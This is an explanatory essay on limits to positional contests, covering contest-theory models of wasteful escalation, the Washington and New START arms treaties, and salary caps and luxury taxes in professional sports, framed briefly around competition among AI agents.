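# Limits on contests for rank, and whether they could restrain competition among AI agents

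## How a contest for rank wastes effort, and what a cap can do

In a positional contest, a competitor's reward depends on its rank, not on its absolute performance. Examples include elections, league championships, arms races between states, and high-speed trading on a stock exchange, where the fastest order takes the profit however small its lead. If all the competitors train harder, spend more or buy better equipment, they can easily finish in the same order as they started, but poorer. Escalation is a rise in effort or spending by all sides that leaves their ranking roughly unchanged.

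States, sports leagues, exchanges and universities have tried to limit escalation, most often with a cap, a rule that sets a maximum on some input to a contest, such as money, tonnage, time, computing power or entries. Escalation can also occur among AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as searching, bidding, buying or applying on behalf of a person or organisation, called the principal. Two principals whose agents apply for the same job are in a positional contest. The platform operator, which runs the market or contest, decides who may enter and sets the rules, is usually best placed to limit it.

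### Frank's suits and weapons

The economist Robert Frank of Cornell University has argued since the 1980s that ordinary economic life is full of such contests. *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?* (Frank, 2008) starts from the job interview, where a suit makes a good impression if it compares well with the other candidates' suits. When a few candidates wear expensive custom suits, the rest look worse by comparison, and the best response for each may be to spend more too. Once they have all done so, each has the same chance of the job as at the start. A positional externality is the harm that one competitor's extra effort does to rivals by lowering their relative standing. The term follows the economics of pollution, where an externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the polluter.

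Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, uses the example of rival states to explain why spending becomes excessive on some things and not on others. Each state divides its resources between weapons and its citizens' consumption. Consuming less than a rival is uncomfortable, but being less well armed may mean losing independence. Each state therefore shifts resources into weapons, and both end up consuming less without being any safer. If rank mattered equally in weapons and consumption, there would be no race, because a state would lose in one kind of rank what it gained in the other. Frank finds a similar imbalance in private life. He reports that most people would rather have a 3,000-square-foot house among neighbours with 2,000 than a 4,000-square-foot house among neighbours with 6,000. Yet most would also rather have four weeks of holiday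 where others have six than two weeks where others have one. On this account, people buy too much house and too little leisure because rank matters more to them in housing.

Rivals in such a race have a common interest in limiting it. Frank (1998), in *Social norms as positional arms control agreements*, calls these limits "positional arms control agreements" and includes both formal and informal ones. The formal ones include random drug tests for athletes and fixed ages for starting kindergarten. The informal ones include norms of modest consumption, a tacit understanding among news organisations not to dwell on lurid stories, and students' shunning of "nerds". The last example is awkward, because a norm that keeps students from outworking their classmates also keeps them from learning.

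Job candidates who have never met cannot sign an agreement with each other, and Frank concedes that private bargains are often impractical, so he turns to the state. He adopts John Stuart Mill's rule that the state may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others, and argues that many positional externalities count as such harm because they cause tangible economic costs as well as hurt feelings.

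### What the waste comes to

The American economist Gordon Tullock developed the standard model of contests. In 1967 he argued that economists understated the cost of monopolies because they left out what firms spend to obtain them, according to the textbook chapter *An Introduction to Contests*. Alexander Graham Bell, for example, faced 600 lawsuits in securing his telephone patent. In the model's simplest form, which Tullock published in 1980, a competitor's chance of winning equals its share of all the effort in the contest.

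Let n equal rivals compete for a prize worth V, and let each pay for its effort whether it wins or not. A rival that spends x when total spending is S wins with probability x/S, so it expects to gain Vx/S − x. One further unit of spending raises its chance of winning by about (S − x)/S². It pays to add units until V(S − x)/S² has fallen to 1, the price of a unit. Equal rivals all stop at the same x, so S equals nx, and the condition reduces to

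x = (n − 1)V/n².

Together the rivals spend (n − 1)V/n, and each expects a net gain of V/n². In *The theory of contests*, Corchón (2007) derives the same result as a special case of a broader formula.

With a prize of 100, two rivals spend 25 each. Together they use up half the value of the prize, and each has the same one-in-two chance of winning as if neither had spent anything. Ten rivals spend 9 each, or 90 in total, and each expects a net gain of 1. If a cap limits each of two rivals to 10, both spend the full 10, because each would like to spend more (the best reply to a rival's 10 is about 21.6). Total spending drops from 50 to 20, each still wins half the time, and each rival's expected gain rises from 25 to 40.

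How much rivals spend depends on how strongly effort affects the result. Corchón's formula raises each competitor's effort to an exponent, which is 1 in the simple model. If the exponent is 0.5, two rivals spend 12.5 each instead of 25. If it is 0, the winner is chosen by chance and nobody spends anything. At the opposite extreme, the biggest spender always wins. Dietl, Franck and colleagues (2009), in *Contest Theory and its Applications in Sports*, give the footrace as an example and treat it as an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays but only the highest bidder gets the prize. The difference matters for caps because a cap can raise total spending in an all-pay auction with two bidders, but Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, showed that this does not happen in Tullock's contest.

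A rule can limit escalation without capping anything, by weakening the link between effort and reward. A threshold lottery picks winners at random from everyone who meets a set standard, so effort beyond the standard does not improve anyone's chances. Exchanges have two devices of this sort. A speed bump adds a short, deliberate delay to incoming orders. A batch auction collects orders over an interval and clears them together at one price, so arriving first within the interval brings no advantage. A luxury tax instead charges for spending above a threshold, which makes escalation more expensive without forbidding it.

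Real rivals are seldom equal, and a cap on spending between unequal rivals also changes their chances of winning. Suppose one contender values the prize at 300 and the other at 100. By the formula that Dietl and colleagues give, the first spends 56.25, the second spends 18.75, and the first wins three times in four. With a cap of 10, both spend the same amount and have an even chance of winning. The weaker contender's expected gain rises from 6.25 to 40, while the stronger one's falls from about 169 to 140. Corchón shows that a contender who values the prize more than about 2.4 times as highly as its rival does better in an open contest than it would by spending nothing and having an even chance. Favourites thus have reason to resist limits, and an underdog may propose one simply to improve its own position.

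### What a cap needs in order to hold

The saving lasts only while both sides keep to the cap. If one of the two equal rivals secretly goes from 10 to its best reply of 21.6, its chance of winning rises to 68 percent and its expected gain from 40 to about 46.8, while the honest rival's gain drops to 21.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, yet both are worse off if both cheat. The cap therefore needs verification, a way for others to check that competitors have kept to it, that is strong enough to remove the temptation. A fine does so only if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the 6.8 gained by cheating. If inspectors catch one cheat in four, the fine must be at least about 27. Verification also requires evidence, so a cap on payments through a bank is easier to enforce than a cap on hours of study at home,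 which leave no record.

Agreement also gets harder as the number of parties grows. Zagare's *Multilateral Arms Races* extends the prisoner's dilemma to three states and finds that even one additional state makes the structural difficulties many times greater. It also finds that a pause can still be rational for all of them if some subset gains by forming a coalition.

A cap also fails if competitors can get the same advantage by another route. Displacement is the movement of competition from the capped input to an uncapped one. If the two rivals can buy a second input that works just as well at the same price, each spends 10 on the capped input and 15 on the other, and the total returns to 50. A poorer substitute does less damage. When both rivals are at the cap of 10, a little more effort is worth 2.5 times its normal price to whichever of them adds it. A substitute that costs twice as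 much for the same effect therefore still draws 5 from each, and one that costs 2.5 times as much draws nothing. Stricter caps are more vulnerable to displacement because they make extra effort more valuable. Under a cap of 5, a little more effort is worth five times its normal price, so rivals would buy any substitute that costs less than that.

Formal models of contests with several kinds of effort suggest that shifting effort from one activity to others need not increase total waste. In *Additive multi-effort contests* (Hausken, 2020), where each kind of effort has an effect by itself, players with more kinds available cut back on one, turn to others, and can waste less overall. *Multi-activity contests* (Arbatskaya and Mialon, 2008) finds that a restriction on one activity raises total effort in the others if and only if it makes the contest more balanced, but that it still tends to reduce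 waste. The restrictions to check for displaced effort are therefore those that do most to level a contest.

The other way to escape a cap is to leave the capped contest for a rival one, such as a breakaway league or another platform. Sports leagues keep their members better than most contests do, because a championship loses much of its value once there are two. Dietl and colleagues point out that a single club owner has no real option except to shut down or sell the team. A group of clubs, however, can threaten to found a competing league, even one that is unlikely to succeed.

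Newcomers can also undo a cap. In Corchón's treatment of free entry, rivals join until the contest pays no better than ordinary work. If ordinary work pays 1, a prize of 100 attracts ten rivals who spend 9 each, so the cap of 10 that greatly reduced spending between two rivals has no effect. A cap of 5 does reduce what each rival spends, but this makes the contest more attractive and six more rivals join, so total spending falls only from 90 to 80. Sabin (2007) notes in *Antitrust and Positional Arms Races* that people also tend to overrate their own chances. That would attract still more rivals.

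### Rivalry that produces something

Much rivalry also brings benefits, which this section has so far left out. In *Creative Destruction versus Robert Frank's Progressive Consumption Tax*, McClure and Lee (2024) argue against Frank that when the rich buy for show, they pay for the experiments that later make goods cheap. A Ford Model T cost $850 in 1909, when hardly anyone but the wealthy bought one. By 1924 the price was about $260 and nearly half of American households owned one. The first mobile phones were bulky status symbols, and people whom Americans consider poor now carry far better ones. By this argument, a limit on buying for show (McClure and Lee have Frank's proposed tax in mind) would cut the process short.

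Writers who take positional waste seriously accept part of this. Sabin observes that patent law deliberately creates a winner-take-all contest, because without the large reward firms would invest much less in risky inventions. Corchón would have a planner stop many contests over monopoly rights and perhaps subsidise contests in research and development. In the model, suppose each unit of effort costs 1 and is worth b to people outside the contest. The cap on two rivals saves them 30 and deprives outsiders of 30 times b, so it does good if b is below 1 and harm if b is above 1.

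In 2006 Frank answered earlier critics who said that a tax on consumption would slow innovation. In the passage that McClure and Lee quote, he argues that the tax would shift spending towards investment, and that innovation need not slow because makers of capital goods innovate too. McClure and Lee reply that innovation in capital goods depends on what happens in consumer goods. Frank's broader case for limits is that contests for rank are wasteful. In 1998 he defined a positional arms race as an escalating pattern of "mutually offsetting investments". He holds that harm to rivals is necessary to justify a limit but not sufficient, because the limit also does harm. In *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class*, Frank (2004) imagines people who would pay $1,000 to wear purple shirts and others who would pay $2,000 not to see them. He does not think these figures are enough to justify a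 ban, even though it looks efficient, because the freedom to choose one's clothes has a value beyond the single case and people can get used to a colour. A family that falls behind its neighbours in housing has less room to adjust if its children end up in a worse school.

A limit that applied only to mutually offsetting effort would avoid the objection about useful rivalry. Such a limit is hard to draw because the same effort often both offsets a rival's and produces something of value. An hour of study, for example, raises a student's rank and also teaches the student something. Someone has to estimate b for each contest, and the people who know most about it are usually the competitors, who stand to gain or lose from the estimate.

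Judging a real limit requires knowing which input the rule capped, who checked compliance, what the penalty was, where the competition went instead, who could leave, and whether escalation fell. Enforcing the rule will almost always reduce spending on the capped input, but escalation has fallen only if rivals spend less across all inputs than they would have without the rule.

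## Naval and nuclear arms limits

When the First World War ended, Britain, the United States and Japan had the largest navies, and the American and Japanese navies were still expanding. Japan was aiming for eight battleships and eight armoured cruisers, all less than eight years old, and its naval budget rose nearly fivefold between 1917 and 1921 (Costlow 2022, *Five Arms Control Lessons...*). President Woodrow Wilson began a large American building programme in 1916, and in 1919 he asked Congress for more than 50 additional warships.

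### The Washington treaty

The American government called a conference in Washington in 1921, and five countries signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922. The treaty capped each country's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and of aircraft carriers.

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
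| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The capital-ship figures come from Article IV of the treaty. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) gives rounder figures of 500,000 and 300,000 tons for the three largest navies, which match the treaty's well-known 5:5:3 ratio. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and with a few exceptions the signatories could not begin a new one for ten years. To meet their limits, they scrapped 66 ships, most of them obsolete or unfinished, according to Hoffman, a US Marine officer who taught history at the Naval Academy and defended the treaties in a 1991 article.

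A fixed ratio also kept the navies' ranking the same, whereas Formula One allows its leading teams less computing for car design than the rest. Japan had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage and got 60. Its delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, reported to Tokyo that the Americans would not move. In a reply quoted by Costlow, naval leaders there said they still thought 70 percent essential, but they expected a much more intense building race if the conference failed and knew that Japan could not win it. Hoffman estimates that Japan would have had 55 percent without any agreement, slightly less than the ratio its officers resented.

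American naval spending fell to a sixth of its 1918 level and stayed near there until 1934. Hoffman's comparison with 1918 overstates the treaty's effect, because 1918 was a war year and the cuts began before the conference met. Congress had already rejected Wilson's 1919 request, slowed the 1916 programme and cut spending on crews below what the existing fleet needed. The British cabinet decided in August 1919 to stop all warship construction in progress, and that year it told the armed services to plan on the assumption that there would be no great war for ten years. Between 1923 and 1932, Congress authorised one carrier, 22 other surface ships and six submarines, fewer than the treaties permitted.

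The treaty's own effect shows more clearly in battleships. Japan completed none during the building holiday, which a later treaty extended to about 15 years. The admirals would have preferred to build them. In the American navy's budget requests of the 1920s, modernising battleships came first and carriers came last. In 1934, with the end of the limits in sight, the navy sought seven battleships and one carrier in a single bill. The treaty changed what navies could buy with budgets that legislatures were holding down.

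### Cruisers, carriers and false tonnages

The treaty limited a cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a country could build, so a navy that could not start a battleship could spend the money on cruisers. It had little reason to build small ones, since a rival's 10,000-ton cruiser would outmatch a 7,000-ton one, and the maximum size soon became normal. The naval historian Stephen Roskill, whom Costlow quotes, concluded that the conference had ensured a substantial increase in the size and armament of cruisers. Another historian, Sadao Asada, found that the Japanese navy intended its heavy cruisers as substitutes for battleships and made them faster and more heavily gunned than American ones.

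By 1927 Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers in service or under construction, and the United States had 155,000. Japan's cruiser tonnage was equal to about two-thirds of its battleship allowance. Japan would probably have built some of these cruisers even without the limits on battleships, so the shift from battleships to cruisers accounts for only part of the total.

The cap on battleships also pushed competition into aircraft carriers, which proved more powerful, although the treaty capped those too. The navies had nearly filled their battleship allowances but had hardly begun on their carrier allowances, and the treaty let each convert two existing capital-ship hulls into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The United States converted two unfinished battlecruisers into the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, and Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Hoffman argues that the American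 pair, forerunners of the carriers that won the Pacific war, existed only because of the treaty.

The signatories tried to extend the limits to smaller warships at Geneva in 1927, but France and Italy stayed away and the others could not agree on how to divide the tonnage. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 did set limits, allowing Japan 60 percent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70 percent in light cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines. It mostly held fleets at their existing size, but in 1930 and 1931 Japanese building programmes fell to their lowest level since the war. Hoffman credits the treaty for this fall, though the Japanese government was also cutting its budget and the world economy was in a depression.

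Neither treaty provided for inspections, and each navy declared the tonnage of its own ships. Japan understated the tonnage of some new cruisers by as much as 3,000 tons, nearly a third of the permitted size. The *Lexington* and the *Saratoga* were also about 3,000 tons over their limit. The known cheating was in weight, which foreign observers could not measure, though they could count ships. Hoffman finds no sign that the extra tonnage decided any battle.

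Japan gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal in 1934 and laid the keel of the 72,000-ton battleship *Yamato* in 1937, after the limits had lapsed. The ship was therefore not a further violation, though writers often cite it as one. The ratio had caused resentment in Japan from the start. On the day Japan accepted it, the senior naval officer Katō Kanji reportedly shouted through tears that war with America had begun.

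Britain, the United States and France tried to keep limiting navies without Japan. Their Second London Naval Treaty of 1936 kept the 35,000-ton limit on battleships but included escalator clauses, which loosened the limits if a country outside the treaty went beyond them. The permitted gun calibre would rise from 14 to 16 inches if Japan or Italy did not accept the 14-inch limit by April 1937. Such a clause lets members stay in a treaty without falling behind outsiders, but it also lets the most aggressive outsider set the limit. In 1938 the three governments raised the maximum for a battleship to 45,000 tons. By then, Somogyi and Blanton report, Italy was building battleships over the old limit and France had responded in kind.

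### Launchers and warheads

The United States and the Soviet Union first capped their long-range nuclear weapons in 1972. The agreement, SALT I, froze the number of missile launchers (silos on land and tubes in submarines), which satellites could count. It did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. The United States had begun deploying a missile with three warheads in 1970, so a hundred launchers could threaten three hundred targets, and the Soviet Union soon had missiles with several warheads too. These missiles predated the cap, but with launchers frozen, adding warheads was the obvious way to add strength.

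START I, signed in 1991, assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile and capped the resulting total at 6,000. It also capped launchers at 1,600. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, counted the warheads actually on each missile. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* sets out its limits: 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those not in use. The limit of 800 was meant to stop either side from keeping spare launchers for a sudden expansion. New START still assigned a number to bombers, counting each as one warhead although it could carry 16 to 20 weapons, because both countries normally kept bomber weapons in storage and inspectors would have found none on the aircraft to count.

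Each side gave the other a list of how many warheads each missile carried. Each could then make 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At these bases, the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads, which the hosts could cover as long as they could still be counted. Every missile had a unique identifier, and Russia gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory.

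Suppose Russia had secretly put one extra warhead on a tenth of its roughly 470 deployed missiles, adding 47 warheads, or 3 percent of the limit. With ten such visits a year, each checking one missile picked at random, American inspectors would have had about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile within a year, and about 88 percent within two. So small a gain would hardly have justified the risk of being caught.

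Both sides suspended the inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed them. Russia suspended its part in the treaty in February 2023 over American support for Ukraine, as the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* recounts. Russia promised to keep to the numerical limits but stopped exchanging data, and the United States withheld its own data in response.

Confidence in the numbers soon declined. The US State Department was sure that Russia had not gone far over the limits in 2024, but thought that it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that Russia has about 1,796 deployed warheads, compared with the 1,549 that it declared in September 2022. They attribute the difference to the treaty's rule for bombers and believe that Russia is probably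 still within the limits. Yet their estimate for missiles alone is 1,596, slightly over the limit of 1,550. Outsiders cannot resolve such a small discrepancy without the data exchange.

Uncertainty about a rival's arsenal can cause escalation. Without inspections, intelligence agencies give wider ranges for what the other side might have, and cautious commanders ask for more weapons to cover the upper end. Michael Elliott, who represented the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START talks, explains this in *Nukes Without Limits*, a set of interviews by the Council on Foreign Relations.

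Costlow suggests that New START also led Russia to shift effort into shorter-range nuclear weapons, which the treaty did not cover. Russia developed a ground-launched missile that the United States said violated a separate treaty on intermediate-range weapons. But American officials' estimate of Russia's shorter-range warheads has fallen from 2,000 to 4,000 a decade and a half ago to between 1,000 and 2,000 now, and Kristensen and colleagues note that the large increase the Pentagon predicted five years ago has not happened.

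### Since New START expired

New START could not be extended again and ended on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump called this a good idea but had not formally replied when the treaty expired (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Afterwards, Trump called for a new and better treaty, and a State Department official dismissed the old one as a bad deal. American officials objected that it did not include China or cover Russia's shorter-range weapons. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would respect the limits only as long as the United States did.

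The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that the United States could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months and up to 400 to its land-based missiles over several years. Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. Arming bombers would take only days or weeks. Both countries' deployed arsenals would nearly double if they loaded everything they could, which the Federation thinks is highly unlikely.

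Neither had visibly begun by late 2026. ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) cites estimates of about 1,770 deployed warheads on each side, including weapons stored at bomber bases. Russia successfully tested its long-delayed Sarmat missile in May and said it would enter service by the end of the year, but the treaty had allowed new models within the limits.

The United States has set aside $62 million to reopen the four missile tubes it closed on each of its ballistic missile submarines to comply with New START. In September 2022 it had 659 deployed missiles and bombers, including 220 missiles on 11 submarines, with 20 on each. Adding four missiles to each of those submarines would bring the total to 703, just over the treaty's limit, and Russia's promise depends on the United States staying within that limit.

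In August the Arms Control Association (2026) reported that the United States and Russia were not in contact about nuclear arms control. It also described a Pentagon review that might weaken the case for more long-range weapons while giving shorter-range ones a larger role. That would shift competition into a category of weapons that New START never capped. On 19 November Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they announced no talks on reductions and no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

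### Did the treaties restrain anyone?

Costlow thinks arms treaties usually ratify decisions governments have already made, and the events of 1919 to 1922 support this view well. Britain and the United States were making cuts before they negotiated. Even Katō Tomosaburō, who had designed Japan's plan for eight battleships and eight cruisers, said there was no chance of carrying it out and that he wanted an opportunity to scrap it.

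Hoffman agrees that the Western navies would have been no larger without the treaties, but he disagrees about Japan. In 1936 Japan had 79,000 tons of carriers against an allowance of 81,000, while the United States was more than 50,000 tons below its own allowance. A country that builds right up to a cap would probably have exceeded it without one. Part of Costlow's argument also suggests that the treaties had an effect. He argues that Congress put off new ships because it expected further treaties, that the British Admiralty found it awkward to ask for more carriers, and that the delay gave Japan a reason to attack in 1941, before its enemies caught up. If he is right, the treaties restrained the American and British navies more than the terms required.

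In 1922, Japan's naval leaders could not afford an arms race, but they expected to take part in one if the conference failed. They already wanted to avoid it, and the treaty both recorded that wish and gave them the assurance they needed to act on it.

New START's expiry is a useful test because it removed the cap while the rivalry continued. If the treaty alone had held the arsenals down, they should now start to grow. They have been stable so far, which weakly supports Costlow. But ten months is a short time for forces that take months or years to change, and both countries had planned their modernisation around the treaty's limits. The American programmes are also late and over budget, and Elliott expects the Pentagon to avoid anything that would compete with them for money.

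China was never bound by these limits, and its arsenal is growing fastest. It has more than 600 warheads and is on course for over 1,000 by 2030, according to Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*. Lewis proposes that the United States, Russia and China each pledge to stay at or below 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Satellites can count these, so the pledge would need no inspectors. A warhead limit would require inspections on a scale that China has never accepted. The pledge would go back to counting launchers, however, and Lewis concedes that China could keep adding warheads. By his figures, China has about 492 deployed missiles and bombers, or 642 if it fills all its silos, so it could add another 58 to 208 launchers before the pledge restrained it.

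## Salary caps in team sports and the rival leagues that broke wage limits

A sports league can enforce its limits more easily than the navies of 1922 could enforce theirs, because it registers every player's contract and can reject one that breaks the rules. Wages also differ from battleships because they are the players' income, even when an owner regards them as waste. Owners and players have argued for more than a century over whether limits on pay stop a wasteful race or simply cut wages.

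### Hard caps, soft caps and a tax

The NFL (American football) and the NHL (ice hockey) have hard caps, which clubs may exceed only under narrow rules. The NBA (basketball) has a soft cap, which clubs may exceed in certain ways at a rising cost. Major League Baseball (MLB) has no cap, only a luxury tax.

| League and season | Minimum payroll | Limit | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFL, 2026 | 90% of the cap, averaged over several years | $301.2 million | Forbidden |
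| NHL, 2026–27 | $76.9 million | $104.0 million | Forbidden, except to replace injured players |
| NBA, 2026–27 | $148.5 million | $165.0 million | Allowed in certain ways; tax from $200.4 million |
| MLB, 2026 | None | No cap; tax from $244 million | Tax of 20% to 110% on the excess |

The NFL and its players' union first agree on the players' share of revenue. The 2020 agreement set it at 48 percent from 2021, rising to as much as 48.5 percent in 17-game seasons, according to the *Full term sheet of proposed collective bargaining agreement*. The league then subtracts benefits and gives all 32 clubs the same cap. Player costs, including benefits, are projected to be $378.8 million per club in 2026, according to Fox Sports' *NFL salary cap hits new milestone at $301.2 million*.

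A cap tied to revenue requires someone to check the clubs' income as well as their wages. The *NFL Collective Bargaining Agreement*, published by Over the Cap, gives this job to an accounting firm that the league and the players' union, the NFLPA, appoint jointly. The union also runs its own yearly audits. The NFLPA (2021) says the two sides fight hardest over what counts as revenue, because the clubs want to include less of it. Players also share the losses when revenue falls, as they did after the pandemic season, when the cap fell from $198.2 million to $182.5 million.

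NFL clubs can still move spending between years. A signing bonus counts against the cap in equal parts over up to five seasons, so a club that pays a $50 million bonus and spreads it over five seasons uses only $10 million of this year's cap. In 2010, the league had no cap for one season because its labor agreement was expiring, and Washington and Dallas put several years of pay into that season. The league later took $36 million of cap space from Washington and $10 million from Dallas, even though there had been no cap that season.

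The NHL calculates a midpoint, $90.4 million for 2026–27, and sets the cap 15 percent above it and the minimum payroll 15 percent below. No player may earn more than a fifth of the cap. NHL clubs have also spread pay over time. In 2010 the New Jersey Devils gave Ilya Kovalchuk a 17-year contract worth $102 million, with $95 million of it in the first ten years and $550,000 in each of the last five. Because the cap counted the yearly average, Kovalchuk would have used only $6 million of it even in seasons when he earned $11.5 million. An arbitrator rejected the contract, and in 2013 the league limited contracts to eight years.

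Another gap was the injury rule, which lets clubs exceed the cap by the salaries of players on long-term injured reserve, according to 93.5 The Lloyd. The Tampa Bay Lightning were without Nikita Kucherov for the whole 2020–21 regular season and used his cap space on other players. He returned for the first playoff game, when the cap no longer applied, and Tampa won the championship with a squad about $18 million over the cap. The league extended the cap to playoff line-ups in 2025–26.

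The NBA's cap restricts clubs that want to sign other clubs' players but lets them exceed it to keep their own. A tax and limits on transactions make this soft cap work much like a hard cap set about a quarter higher. Above $200.4 million, a club pays a tax that starts at $1 for each extra dollar of salary. The rate rises to $4.75 by the time a payroll reaches $221.7 million, called the second apron, and clubs that have paid the tax in most recent years owe $2 more per dollar. Clubs above the second apron, or the lower first apron, also lose some ways of acquiring players. In 2025–26, a club above the first apron could use an allowance of only $5.7 million for a new signing, instead of $14.1 million, according to Front Office Sports. Some transactions also commit a club to staying below an apron for the season. Spotrac found several clubs that began 2025–26 with empty roster places because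 they had no room under an apron to fill them.

Baseball's tax is simpler. The Los Angeles Dodgers opened the 2026 season with a payroll of $415.2 million, $171.2 million over the threshold. Because they have been over it for at least three years running, they owe 50 percent on the first $20 million of the excess, 62 percent on the next $20 million, 95 percent on the next $20 million and 110 percent on the remaining $111.2 million. The tax comes to about $164 million. One more player at $20 million a year would cost the club $42 million in salary and tax.

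In the two-rival contest with a prize of 100, a tax of 110 percent on spending above 10 would cut each rival's spending from 25 to about 11.9. Such a tax restrains equal rivals well, but the Dodgers are far richer than most of their rivals. *MLB owners propose a salary cap for the first time* (Blum, 2026) reports that they spent $515 million on payroll and tax in 2025, more than seven times the Miami Marlins' payroll, and won a second straight World Series (baseball's championship). They also lowered their tax bill by postponing wages. Shohei Ohtani's contract promises $700 million for ten seasons, but $680 million of it is due after those seasons end, so the tax counts it as about $46 million a year instead of $70 million.

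### Payrolls, balance and who gets the money

The NHL offers the clearest comparison of a league before and after a cap. Arthur Levitt, a former head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission whom the league hired to examine its finances, found that players received 75 percent of revenue in 2002–03. The union disputed his accounting. The owners then locked the players out for the whole 2004–05 season, and the settlement cut existing contracts by 24 percent, set the players' share of revenue at 54 percent and introduced a cap of $39 million. The cap has since grown by almost 5 percent a year, and the NFL's cap is nearly nine times its 1994 level. A cap tied to revenue can therefore cut the players' share sharply at first, but pay then grows with revenue.

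Caps also narrow the spread of payrolls, especially when paired with a minimum. The richest NHL club may spend up to 35 percent more than the poorest. In baseball, the Dodgers' opening payroll in 2026 was five times Miami's.

Narrowing the gap between clubs' payrolls does not necessarily make contests closer. In *The Baseball Players' Labor Market* (1956), the economist Simon Rottenberg examined the reserve clause, which bound a player to his club for as long as the club wanted him. Owners said the clause kept rich clubs from taking all the best players, but Rottenberg argued that those clubs would get them anyway. If a player adds $100,000 to a small club's income and $150,000 to a big one's, both clubs gain if the big club buys his contract for a price in between. Under free agency, the player makes the same move but keeps the money himself. On this argument, pay rules mainly determine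 who gets the value of a player's talent and have little effect on where he plays.

An arbitrator's ruling ended baseball's reserve clause in 1975, which made it possible to test Rottenberg's prediction. The average salary rose from about $51,500 in 1976 to about $370,000 in 1985. Rodney Fort and James Quirk compared seasons before and after the change in *Cross-subsidization, Incentives, and Outcomes in Professional Team Sports Leagues* (1995) and found, as Rottenberg had predicted, no clear change in how evenly wins were spread among clubs.

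A hard cap, by contrast, stops the big club from paying for the extra talent at all. Fort and Quirk concluded that an enforceable cap was the only common device that should even out a league. Such a cap should also create a constant temptation to evade it, since the player is still worth more in the big city. Kovalchuk's contract fits that prediction.

The best-known favourable study is *The Impact of Free Agency and the Salary Cap on Competitive Balance in the National Football League* (2006), by Andrew Larsen, Aju Fenn and Erin Spenner. They measured how concentrated wins were in each season, allowed for other influences such as new clubs and strikes, and found that the league was more even after free agency began in 1993 and the cap in 1994. Because the two reforms came so close together, the study cannot show how much of the change came from the cap. The cap also did not prevent long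 runs of success. Kansas City played in five of the six Super Bowls for the 2019 to 2024 seasons.

Comparisons between leagues are even harder to interpret, because the nature of the sport may affect balance more than its pay rules do. Economists often measure imbalance by dividing the spread of clubs' winning percentages by the spread that coin tosses would produce. The ratio is typically around 1.5 in the NFL, near 2 in baseball and above 2.5 in the NBA, which had a cap for most of the period studied. David Berri and colleagues suggest in *The Short Supply of Tall People* (2005) that basketball is uneven because it draws on a tiny pool of very tall athletes, so a few exceptional ones can dominate.

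The effect of a luxury tax depends on who receives the proceeds. In a model by Helmut Dietl, Markus Lang and Stephan Werner (2010), the league taxes high-spending clubs and gives the money to low-spending ones. This makes the league more balanced but raises total pay, because the subsidised clubs hire more talent than the taxed clubs give up.

The Premier League, the top division of English football, has adopted a spending limit that does little for competitive balance. In November 2025 its clubs voted 14 to 6 to replace their old limit on losses with a squad cost ratio, starting in 2026–27. A club's spending on wages, transfer costs and agents' fees may total up to 85 percent of its football revenue plus its net profit on player sales. A club that exceeds the limit pays a levy, and one that exceeds it by a lot can lose league points. Clubs in European competitions must also meet a 70 percent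 limit set by UEFA, the European governing body. Under the 85 percent rule, a club with £700 million of revenue can spend £595 million and a club with £200 million can spend £170 million, so the limit preserves the clubs' order much as the Washington ratio preserved the navies'. At the same meeting the clubs rejected a common ceiling of five times the central payments (mainly television money) that the bottom club receives. The players' union had threatened to sue over that ceiling.

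### The baseball lockout of 2026

Baseball's owners demanded a cap in 1994. The players went on strike, the league cancelled the World Series, and the owners eventually withdrew the demand. They did not propose another cap until 28 May 2026, when they suggested a maximum payroll of $245.3 million, a minimum of $171.2 million and an even split of revenue. In June they also proposed limiting most free agents' contracts to five years and 15 percent of the cap, and ending deferred pay, according to BNN Bloomberg's *MLB proposes limiting free agent contracts to 5 years* (2026). In November they moved the proposed start of the cap to 2028, because clubs had already promised too much pay for 2027, and raised the maximum to $258.2 million and the minimum to $180.2 million.

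The union instead opened by asking for a tax threshold of $300 million, a minimum salary of $1.5 million and penalties for clubs that spend too little, Yardbarker reports. With no agreement, the owners locked the players out at 12:01 a.m. on 2 December. The lockout stops signings and trades and bars players from club facilities. The two sides have met 25 times since May and expect to talk again this month, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Hours after MLB starts lockout* (2026). The season is due to open on 24 March.

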